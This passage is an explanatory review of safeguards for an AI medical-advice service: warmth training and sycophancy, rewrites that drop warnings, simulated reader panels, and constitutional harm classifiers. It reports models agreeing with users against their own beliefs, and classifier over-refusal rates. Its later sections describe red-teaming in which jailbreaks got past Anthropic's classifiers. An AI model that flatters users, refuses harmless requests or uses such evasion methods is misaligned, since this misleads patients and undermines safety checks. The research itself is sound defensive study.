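Shi and colleagues argue that the training data may explain much of the damage. They used a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three versions of it. One version kept the original replies, another made every reply warm, and an adaptive version varied the tone by subject. Averaging their results over the three models gives these scores (percentage correct) on tests that both studies used:

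| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |

Training on the original replies did as much harm as training on warm ones. For small models, this is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can cause losses that look like an effect of warmth.

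This does not overturn the earlier result. The models in the cold-style control were trained on the same conversations as the warm models and mostly kept their accuracy. They were also larger, and Ibrahim and colleagues had already suggested that small models are more vulnerable to damage from fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked for free-text answers, which give a model under social pressure to agree more room to hedge or give way, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for the medical and common-falsehood questions.

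Shi and colleagues' second experiment tested warmth more directly, using a smaller training set that matched the test tasks and contained warm and adaptive replies to the same user prompts. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the average score fell from 50 to 35 after warm training but was 52 after adaptive training. In the experiment with the larger set, however, the warm models scored higher on MASK than the models trained on the original replies (55 against 46). The effect of warmth evidently depends on what else the models learn from the training data.

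Personality instructions can have a similar effect to warmth training. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), nine of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters. Of the other four, one agreed with the user every time regardless of the character, and another, GPT-OSS 20B, became less sycophantic as the character became more agreeable.

A prompt should ask for warmth only where it helps. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried. But results on one model may not hold for another. The instruction to be warm everywhere raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65% and lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

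A user's tone can also change the answer. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, the untrained Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes offered crisis-support resources instead of answering. A patient who writes that their back pain is unbearable still needs the warning about lisinopril, so a tone module that reacts to distress should add to the medical answer, not replace it.

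### What a rewrite can lose

A rewriter that edits a finished draft has a narrower job than a model trained to be warm, but it can still change the content. Suppose the fact checker has corrected the draft to "Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen, because it can raise your blood pressure." The rewriter might change this to "Sorry about your back! Ibuprofen can nudge blood pressure up a little, so do mention it to your pharmacist some time." It has removed the advice to ask before taking the drug and added the claim that the effect is small. A fact check run before the edit doesn't cover the text that the patient receives.

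*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) describes a system in which a language model interviews an author, extracts the content into a structured record, and then answers readers' questions from that record. In a small trial using five published computer science papers, the researchers judged that the record captured abstracts and main contributions with about 85–90% accuracy, but detailed methods and statistics with only 60–70%. The trial did not involve changes of tone, but it shows what can be lost when a model passes on someone else's meaning. For example, an exact figure such as "94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy".

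When the model processed one interview ten times, a limitation that the author had mentioned appeared in only seven of the records. In a separate test with 50 questions, the system accurately answered 82% of those answerable from the record and invented answers to 31% of the rest. For a medical rewriter, the lost numbers and limitations are the more worrying result, because leaving out doses or exceptions can make advice unsafe.

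A method from diagram generation could help catch such losses. *From Fluent to Useful* (Mondal, 2026) describes one critic that checks whether a diagram includes everything its purpose requires, and another that turns the diagram's contents into questions and compares the answers with the source paper. For the ibuprofen rewrite, the first critic would check whether the text answers "When should the patient consult a pharmacist?" and find that "before you take it" was missing. The second would check how large the rise in blood pressure is and find no support in the source for "a little".

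### EmoAgent

Checking one answer at a time can miss harm that builds up over a conversation, so a safeguard against this harm has to track the whole conversation. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) found cumulative safety failures in mental-health conversations that existing fixed tests missed.

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such harm and a safeguard against it. In the test, language models play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis and talk to popular characters on Character.AI, a role-play chatbot service. Each simulated patient fills in a clinical questionnaire before and after a ten-round conversation. For each condition, each character had 24 conversations in each of two dialogue styles, eight with each of three patients.

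Depression scores rose in 34% of conversations in one style and 45% in the other, and delusion scores rose in 92% and 95%. These rates count even a one-point rise. A stricter measure counts only rises of at least five points on the 27-point depression questionnaire, a change that clinicians consider meaningful. By that measure, Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive, had the highest rate, at 29%. Common faults in the conversations that went badly included a harsh tone, a lack of empathy and agreement with the patient's negative beliefs. A filter for hostility alone would miss that agreement.

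The safeguard, EmoGuard, reads the conversation every three turns. One module looks for distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A manager combines their findings into advice for the character's model, which still writes the reply. EmoGuard does not block anything, so a harmful reply between two checks will reach the user. If the three modules and the manager each need one model call, EmoGuard adds about four calls every three turns.

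EmoGuard can also learn from its failures. When a patient's depression score rises by at least three points, a language model playing a psychologist looks for the cause, and the system adds the finding to the modules' instructions.

In tests on two high-risk pairings of character and style, the share of conversations with a clinically meaningful worsening fell to zero, from 9.4% in one pairing and 4.2% in the other. In a third pairing, it fell from 33.3% to zero with the full safeguard, to 8.3% without the distress module, and to 20.8% without the dialogue module. This suggests that advice on what to say next mattered more than detecting the user's mood.

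These results are less certain than the zeros suggest. If the tests used 24 conversations per pairing, as before, 4.2% would be a single conversation. The starting rates also vary widely between experiments. With the same style, Alex's was 29.2% in the first experiment and 9.4% in the safeguard test, and Qiu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also developed and tested EmoGuard with the same kind of simulated patient, so it may be tuned to the simulation.

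The results also depend heavily on which model plays the patients. In conversations with Alex in the other style, none of the patients played by GPT-4o became meaningfully worse, compared with 46% of those played by Claude 3 Haiku. Qiu and colleagues describe the trends across the two models as similar, but the gap is so large that the rates are weak evidence of how often real users would come to harm. A service would need trials with people, under clinical supervision, before relying on the safeguard.

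## Trying an answer on simulated readers

A reply can be true and well phrased and still lead a patient to do something unsafe, as with the three true sentences about ibuprofen that together sounded like a yes. Developers can check for this by showing the reply to simulated readers and asking what they would do next. Each reader responds to a single reply, unlike the simulated patients in EmoAgent, who held whole conversations.

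### Running a panel

In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure they used in twelve studies for companies. The first step is to choose the audience. If the aim is to estimate how common a reaction is, the panel has to match the real population in age, health and so on. For finding problems, it is better to include many readers who are likely to struggle, such as people who find health information hard to understand, which Zhu and colleagues call stress-test sampling. This suits the ibuprofen reply, but the share of such a panel that misreads the reply can't be used as an estimate of the share of patients who would.

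The next step is to describe the readers. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain hospital discharge instructions, describes patients at two levels of health literacy. Low-literacy patients can't reliably read a prescription label, get dosing intervals wrong, and nod along instead of admitting confusion. High-literacy patients read labels accurately and notice conflicts in a treatment plan. A developer could write a low-literacy and a high-literacy version of each ibuprofen reader, keeping the age, back pain and lisinopril prescription the same. Zhu and colleagues use matched pairs like these to isolate the effect of one trait.

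The reader's prior knowledge is harder to control. A language model playing the patient was probably trained on text about ibuprofen and lisinopril, so it may choose to ask a pharmacist even when the reply gives no reason to. One way to measure this effect is to put the same questions to readers who have seen no reply.

Each reader then sees one version of the reply in a separate model call, and the versions should differ only in the wording under test. Every reader answers the same questions, for example:

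- What will you do now: take ibuprofen, ask a pharmacist or doctor first, or avoid it?
- What does the reply mean for someone who takes lisinopril?

The order of the options should vary between simulated readers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that reversing the order changed about 10% of the answers that two Claude models gave to US survey questions. Only 1% to 3% of answers changed when the same prompt was run twice.

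Finally, the developer counts the answers by group. In this invented example, 50 readers at each literacy level see each version, and the table shows how many take it as permission to use ibuprofen without asking anyone.

| Version | High literacy | Low literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft: "Yes, ibuprofen is fine" | 31 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Corrected: "Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen" | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
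| Friendly rewrite: "do mention it to your pharmacist some time" | 9 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

The friendly rewrite misleads 36% of the panel overall, but more than half of the readers with low literacy. The corrected version does much better, and the difference helps the developer find the words missing from the rewrite, "before you take".

### Before release or on every answer

The invented test needs 300 model calls, one for each reader and version. Running it once for the 500 most common questions about medicines would take 150,000 calls. A service that gave 100,000 medical answers a day and showed each one to 100 readers would need 10 million calls a day, and even a panel of ten readers would need a million. The calls can run in parallel, so the user might wait only as long as the slowest reader takes, but the number of calls stays the same.

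A single response from each reader is also noisy. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify recommend averaging several responses per reader and estimate that five to ten are enough to remove much of the noise. That would multiply the number of calls by five to ten.

Testing before release is much cheaper and gives people time to investigate surprising results. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes such tests for chatbots that advise patients in Kenya, South Africa and India on how urgently they need care. The researchers based the simulated users on real conversations, and local teams checked them. The tests reduced the number of failures that reached real users but did not eliminate them, partly because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones. The services therefore still need monitoring after release.

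A service that wants a live check could replace the panel with one simulated reader that has no detailed description. Leaving out the description may lose little accuracy, since the best direct comparison found that detailed descriptions did not make predictions much better.

### A panel against a generic reader

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used records from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story on its visitors and counted the clicks. The study selected 190 tests with a clear winner and had two models predict the results. Each model returned complete data for 188 of the tests.

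The panel had ten simulated readers, called personas. One was a 68-year-old retiree who clicks on heartwarming stories and avoids headlines that feel like tricks. The model received each persona's age group, gender, main social media platform and news habits, and rated how likely that person was to click on a headline, from 0 to 1. It rated each headline three times per persona, and the average of the 30 scores was the panel's prediction. For comparison, the same model also rated each headline 30 times as "a typical U.S. social-media news reader in 2014".

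| | Panel | Generic reader | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best headline, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% | 15.7 (7.1 to 24.0) |
| Picked the best headline, GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% | 19.7 (10.6 to 28.7) |
| Picked the worst headline, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4% | 47.5% | 4.2 (−4.1 to 12.3) |
| Picked the worst headline, GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 52.1% | 9.0 (0.0 to 17.6) |

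Random guessing would find the best headline about 30% of the time, judging by a larger set of 399 tests that includes these, so the panel did only moderately better than chance. The study gave partial credit when several headlines tied for the top score, which mattered for Gemini's generic reader because it gave every headline the same score in 51 of the 188 tests.

On the larger set, Maiorano tried six ways of combining the personas' scores. The best found the winner 39.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the generic reader, so simple averaging does not explain the panel's disadvantage. The generic reader may draw on general knowledge about headlines that role-play obscures, but Maiorano did not test this explanation.

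The results may not generalise far, because the study used one panel and one wording of the prompt. The headlines are old and public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The prompt described a social media reader and left out the picture, while the real clicks came from visitors to Upworthy's own site. Maiorano had also already examined the results of these tests, and choosing only those with a clear winner may have changed how hard the task was.

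Upworthy's random assignment of visitors was also unreliable for part of 2013 and early 2014. Without the tests from that period, the generic reader still led at finding the best headline, by 11.4 points with Gemini and 22.4 with GPT-4.1. But Gemini's advantage at ranking all the headlines in a test was no longer statistically clear.

On Reddit, the panel did better than the generic reader, picking the title with the highest share of upvotes 40.3% of the time, compared with 30.2%. This evidence is weaker, because the time of posting affects votes and the surviving records do not show how the study chose its Reddit sample. But it still shows that personas don't always make predictions worse. Maiorano, who discloses a commercial interest in tools that simulate audiences, concludes only that anyone using a panel should compare it with a generic reader.

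For a safety check, the results on the worst headline are arguably more relevant than those on the best, since the aim is to catch the version that misleads people. Neither the generic reader nor the panel had a clear advantage there, though the panel took far more thought to design. Clicking on a headline is also different from understanding medical advice. A panel can still report results for separate groups, which a generic reader can't, but this is only useful if the differences between groups are real.

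### Twelve industry cases

Zhu and colleagues' studies show how much the descriptions can change a result. One tested an engagement letter, the contract an accounting firm sends to a client. The 400 personas represented existing business clients in India, split equally among the 16 combinations of four attitudes to trust and four economic motivations. They judged the original letter and versions with new payment terms, a new limit on the firm's liability, or both. The researchers then repeated the test without personas. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol would sign the letter as it stood or ask for only minor changes.

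| Letter | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25% | 0% |
| New liability limit only | 11.50% | 46.25% |
| Both changes | 28.75% | 30.75% |
| Both changes minus liability limit only | +17.25 points | −15.50 points |

Based on the run with personas, the firm should make both changes, but based on the run without them, it should leave the payment terms alone. Zhu and colleagues caution that the two runs also used differently assembled prompts, so the missing personas may not explain the whole reversal. No real clients judged the letters, so we can't know which recommendation was right. Maiorano's study did have real outcomes to compare against, and the personas made its predictions for the Upworthy headlines worse.

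Some results may only repeat what the persona descriptions say. None of the 100 personas with a hostile attitude to trust accepted the letter with both changes, whether GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5 played them. Real clients who distrust their accountant might behave that way, but a model told to be hostile might refuse almost anything. In a study of access to healthcare in India, all 212 personas with complete answers about their medicines counted as not taking them as prescribed. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking the questionnaire and the simulation for faults.

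The choice of model also matters. In a study of a service that inspects flats and cars for remote buyers, two OpenAI models answered for the same 1,000 customers in five situations. They chose the same price band only 27% of the time, but they agreed that the main obstacle was distrust of the inspector. One model gave this reason for 92.1% of customers and the other for 95.6%.

The most useful findings are those a person can confirm without trusting the simulation. On an industrial software company's website, simulated visitors complained that links marked "try for free" led to sales forms, which anyone can check by clicking the links. Similarly, if simulated patients overlook the advice to ask a pharmacist, an editor can reread the reply and decide whether the advice is hard to find.

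Zhu and colleagues present all twelve sets of results as hypotheses to test with people. Their confidence intervals cover variation within the simulation, not the gap between simulated and real users, so a narrow interval is no evidence that real clients would agree.

### How simulated respondents differ from people

Other researchers have compared simulated respondents with real ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models can correctly show whether an effect exists and which way it goes, but not necessarily its size or how it varies between groups.

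However, models also show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulated panel might therefore respond differently to two wordings of the ibuprofen reply that real patients would treat alike.

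Differences between groups are especially unreliable. Chen and colleagues asked four models to answer survey questions as people with given demographic traits. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the more capable of the two Claude models tested, typically made the gaps between groups more than twice as large as in real life. When asked which group held a view most strongly, it named the wrong one in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. So the gap between readers with high and low literacy in the invented ibuprofen test might reflect real misunderstanding or a stereotype of people who struggle with labels.

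Asking a model for the probability of each answer, rather than for one person's answer, brought the overall results much closer to the real ones. For the ibuprofen reply, a developer could ask the model what share of patients would take the tablets, check with a pharmacist or avoid them. This is also cheaper than a panel, but two of the four models often failed to return usable probabilities.

Simulated people within a group are too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Across 17 models, the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. Larger models, reasoning and different prompts did not close the gap, but giving the model real symptom patterns helped.

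More personal information helps, but only to a limited extent. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from the backgrounds and earlier answers of people in a Dutch survey panel, then used them to predict the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular surveys, a model with no personal information matched 48% of answers, and the best persona matched 54%. The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on subjective questions and people with unusual answers. This is a serious weakness for a safety check, because the patient who misreads a mostly clear reply may well be unusual.

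Simple statistical methods can simulate people's answers as well as language models can. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. They scored how well each model preserved the patterns in the data, including how answers to different questions were related. The best model scored 0.81, a statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. In Chen and colleagues' study, no model predicted an individual's answer better than a table of the most common answers for each demographic group.

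Most of this evidence comes from surveys, but a patient has to decide what to do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) examined 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Simulated patients could be similarly cautious and ask a pharmacist when a real person with a sore back would just take the tablets. A panel with this bias would pass replies it should flag.

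*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can simulate people's decisions about risk. Its benchmark has 30 tests based on studies of people's attitudes and behaviour around online security and privacy. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. A simulation that showed no effect would score 50 on the behaviour tests, so a middling score can mean that the model missed the effect completely. But scores on some behaviour tests were above 95 when the prompt told the model to reason imperfectly, as people do, and to weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits. This suggests that a panel can work well for some decisions, though a developer needs human data to find out which ones.

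### What would justify a gate

A developer can use a panel for warnings without much validation, because an editor loses only a few minutes if the panel flags a harmless reply. Using the panel as a gate, to decide whether a reply goes out, requires much stronger evidence, because a pass then counts as a reason to believe the reply is safe.

Simulated answers can resemble human answers overall and still produce a wrong estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%. This can happen when errors are more common in one group or for one version. A panel could be right about most readers of the ibuprofen reply but wrong about the effect of moving the warning.

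Persson and colleagues set out what has to hold for simulated responses to reveal the effect of a change on people. Let x be a reader's traits and y* the simulated response. From human data, the researcher estimates a calibration function:

μ(x, y*) = the average human response for readers with traits x and simulated response y*

The estimated effect of changing from version 0 to version 1 is then

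effect = E[μ(X, Y*) | version 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | version 0]

where E stands for an average over readers. This gives the right answer if two conditions hold. Once the traits and the simulated response are known, the version must carry no further information about the human response. And the relationship between simulated and human responses must be the same in the new test as in the human data. A friendly opening that reassures real patients but has no effect on simulated ones would break the first condition.

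Calibration can make a large difference. On the Upworthy headlines, Persson and colleagues found that uncalibrated model responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, while a flexible calibration closed the gap. Random noise in the simulated responses matters here too. With a linear calibration, it shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

where V is the variation in the model's average response among readers with the same traits, σ² is the noise in a single response, and K is the number of responses averaged. If V and σ² are equal, one response per reader halves the estimated effect, while ten recover 91% of it.

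Researchers can partly test the conditions on past human data. They fit μ on some of the data, predict the rest, and check that the average error is close to zero for each version. An average error clearly different from zero shows that the simulation has missed something. But passing the test doesn't prove that the simulation will work for a new text, and Persson and colleagues conclude that a genuinely new change still needs human verification.

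For a gate on medical replies, the comparison should therefore use real patients from the intended audience, randomly assigned to different replies. They would answer the same questions as the panel, and some studies should also record what patients actually do. The developer should fix the model, prompts, reader descriptions and threshold before seeing the human results. The replies should be new, so that the model can't have learned the results in training. Hullman and colleagues note that only one of 53 studies in an earlier review tested models on new scenarios.

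The developer could then calculate the panel's miss rate and false alarm rate as for any other checker, separately for groups such as patients with low health literacy. Suppose a hospital counts a reply as bad if more than 10% of patients wrongly take it as permission. If the panel flagged all 300 bad replies in a test, the hospital could be 95% confident that its miss rate on similar replies was below about 1%. Showing each of those replies to 100 patients would take 30,000 readings, or 3,000 patients reading ten replies each. Measuring false alarms would also require good replies. The panel should also do better than a generic reader and a single question to a model, such as "Could a patient take this as permission?", or its extra expense would bring no benefit.

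Simulated readers would not replace much of this human testing. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, using a statistical correction to avoid bias. The combined data was as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. A hospital would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model behind the panel, because a calibration for one model may not hold for another.

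## Classifiers trained from a written constitution

The harm classifier, the last of the four checkers, must be trained on many examples of forbidden and permitted text. Developers trained some guard models, such as WildGuard, mainly on examples they had collected and labelled. They can also write down what is and isn't allowed in a document called a constitution, and have a language model produce the examples from it. A classifier trained on those examples is called a constitutional classifier.

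### Two uses of a constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first used a constitution for Constitutional AI, its 2022 method of training the answering model on its own revised answers. The principles it published in 2023 drew on sources including the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). *Constitutional adapters* (2026) counts 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the 2026 revision. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write example conversations and rank possible responses, which can then help train later versions.

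The current document relies more on judgment than on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith argue that rules often fail to cover unforeseen situations and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They still favor clear rules where mistakes would be very serious or where flexibility would invite manipulation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) likewise says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

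A constitution for a classifier has a narrower purpose than one for a model that writes answers, because the classifier only has to sort text into allowed and forbidden, often on a single dangerous subject. Weapons are a natural choice because mistakes can do serious harm and some users will try to manipulate the system.

### Writing the rules and the examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's method. One of their constitutions covers chemical weapons and sorts requests and answers into four groups:

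| Group | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry | Acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals | Block |
| Harmless chemistry | Listing common medications and their uses | Allow |
| Harmful, but not chemistry | Making a fake ID, running a Ponzi scheme | Allow |
| Harmless, and not chemistry | Gardening advice, writing a film review | Allow |

The third row looks odd because this classifier has only one job, and other safeguards have to handle fake IDs. The ibuprofen question belongs with the common medications, so it should pass.

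Suppose the hospital writes its own constitution about prescription painkillers. It forbids "helping someone get prescription painkillers without a prescription" and allows "explaining whether a painkiller is safe with another medicine". A language model then writes requests that fit each category, and both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training for this, because an ordinary one would refuse to write much of the forbidden material. Another model filters out any remaining refusals.

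Next, the developer varies the examples so that the classifier doesn't depend on one style of writing. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased them, changed the surrounding instructions and added versions that imitated known jailbreaks. The examples don't need to be labeled separately, because each comes from a category already marked as allowed or forbidden. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which describes a classifier for legal messages, makes it a strict rule that a program chooses the labels first and the text is then written from them.

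### What can go wrong with synthetic examples

A classifier may learn a shortcut instead of the rule. If every training example that mentions a strong painkiller is labeled forbidden, the classifier can score well by flagging the drug's name, but it will then block patients' ordinary questions about the drug. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a test for shortcuts in which developers train a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as length or the presence of a phrase. If this classifier predicts the labels better than chance, the data contains a shortcut.

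*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two constitutional classifiers that anyone can download and that check only requests. Their constitution has 46 policies, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary, so the classifier has to learn the difference in purpose. For example, the counterpart to committing arson might be a fire investigator's question about how a fire started.

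These counterparts address what *HaloGuard 1.0* calls boundary false alarms, which occur on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Baseline false alarms occur on everyday requests that resemble nothing forbidden, so the training set also needs ordinary questions about topics such as cooking and homework. Of the set's 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary.

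An early design translated only the harmful training examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless examples too, which only partly fixed the problem. On a multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in a group of languages that includes Hindi and Tamil, compared with 22.1% in English. These languages had a smaller share of harmful examples, partly because the translating models refused to translate some of them.

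The smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven English-language tests. F1 falls with both misses and false alarms. The best of the other open guard models averaged 87.0, with about nine times as many parameters. This is a strong result for a small model, but it doesn't show how much the paired examples contributed. HaloGuard's developers also imitated the style of the training portions of several of these tests, so its training examples may have resembled the test questions.

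### Training and setting the threshold

In the 2025 system, the input classifier is a language model that reads the request and predicts the word that completes a verdict. The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing, so it gives a new score after every token. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. In simplified notation, training minimises

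loss = λL + Σ B(y, pₖ)

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, pₖ is the predicted probability of harm after k tokens, and B is a penalty that grows as pₖ moves away from y. The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. L is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Including it helps to prevent the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

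In use, a single high score stops the answer for good. Training therefore gradually changes the meaning of pₖ. If sₖ is the score at token k,

pₖ = (1 − ω)sₖ + ω max(s₁, …, sₖ)

At first ω is 0, so each token's score counts separately, which keeps training stable. Three-quarters of the way through training, ω reaches 1, and from then on pₖ is the highest score so far in the answer. A false spike early in a harmless answer then raises the penalty at every later token.

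Sharma and colleagues got better results by starting from a model that had no safety training. Safety training shapes what a model treats as harmful, and this may conflict with the constitution. For example, a safety-trained model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

The classifier's threshold has to be set on data closer to ordinary traffic, because synthetic data contains far more harmful text than real users send. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer conversations than the unguarded model did, and at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless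 requests that models tend to refuse, it could refuse at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model.

### From a new rule to a new classifier

Editing the constitution changes a classifier's behavior only after the classifier is retrained. Suppose the hospital finds that its classifier blocks patients who ask what to do when the pharmacy has run out of their painkillers. The developers add this question to the allowed list, generate and vary examples of it, and retrain the classifier on the old and new data. They then reset the thresholds and repeat the earlier tests, since fixing one fault can introduce another.

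In early experiments with this kind of loop, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding allowed categories that the previous version had blocked too often. The allowed list also affects how many attacks the classifiers miss. When they left out the synthetic examples based on it, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks, even though the training data still included a fixed pool of harmless text. A likely reason is that a classifier that is poor at recognizing harmless chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within the limit on false alarms, and the higher threshold lets more attacks through.

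The smaller HaloGuard model took eight hours to train on two graphics processors and the larger one 31 hours, not counting the time to generate and check the data. A guard model that works from a prompt is easier to change, but in Anthropic's tests, prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked fewer attacks, refused more ordinary requests and cost more to run than the trained classifiers.

### The 2025 system

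Anthropic's first published system placed an input classifier before the model and an output classifier after it. Its best-known results come from two different versions.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Tested by | People, for cash rewards | Automated attacks |
| Main result | No report answered all ten forbidden questions | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
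| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

Anthropic paid people to try to make the prototype fail, a practice known as red-teaming. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues report that none of the 113 submissions got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, a later summary in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty that found one universal jailbreak.

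The prototype was too strict for public use. The later version was practical, requiring 23.7% more computation, but its 4.4% attack success rate comes from automated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. People who can study the system and adapt to it might succeed more often. In about 1.2% of attempts in a related test, the output classifier stopped the answer only after the user would have seen harmful information.

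The figure of 0.38 points comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. It is an average over all subjects. Among 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false alarm rate was 26%. A pharmacist would probably be blocked more often than a patient. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms.

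### Judging both sides together

Each classifier in the 2025 system received only part of the conversation, and adjusting the thresholds can't make up for the missing part. The output classifier had no access to the request, so it couldn't judge an answer whose meaning depended on the request, such as "yes, two a day is fine". The input classifier didn't receive the answer, and some requests look harmless until the model begins to answer.

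Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers exploited this gap. The attacks made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another. Other attacks might degrade the answers less and so be more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it. It checks the request first, then checks the conversation again at intervals as the answer appears. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when given both the request and the answer. The old output classifier was a smaller model, so the new arrangement used about 50% more computing than the old one. Anthropic has since reduced the computing needed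 by first screening conversations with less demanding checks.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both designs by having people try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted it as a serious failure of the design if an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed, by their scoring, as an unguarded model's answer.

| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
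|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Failures per 100,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Failures that covered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The failure rate fell by about half, but the counts are very small. If the two designs were equally strong and the 15 failures fell at random among the 921,000 attempts, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer failures about a quarter of the time. One more failure would have raised its rate from 0.9 to 1.3 per 100,000 attempts. The attempts also aren't independent, since a person may make hundreds of them while developing one attack.

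The two designs also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this matters much, because earlier results suggest the classifier largely determines how well the system resists attack. This is plausible, but a fairer test would have used the same model and attackers for both designs. The best argument for the exchange classifier is that it has information the old pair lacked. The red-teaming result is consistent with that argument but is too small to prove it.

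### What written rules cover badly

Vague rules are one difficulty. If the hospital forbids "irresponsible advice about medicines", the examples will reflect how the generating model interprets "irresponsible", and the classifier will learn that interpretation. Even Anthropic's chemical weapons constitution allows "very basic or vague information", which leaves open how basic the information has to be. Examples help only if they include difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of OpenAI's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model how to handle hard cases. Synthetic training data could easily have the same problem.

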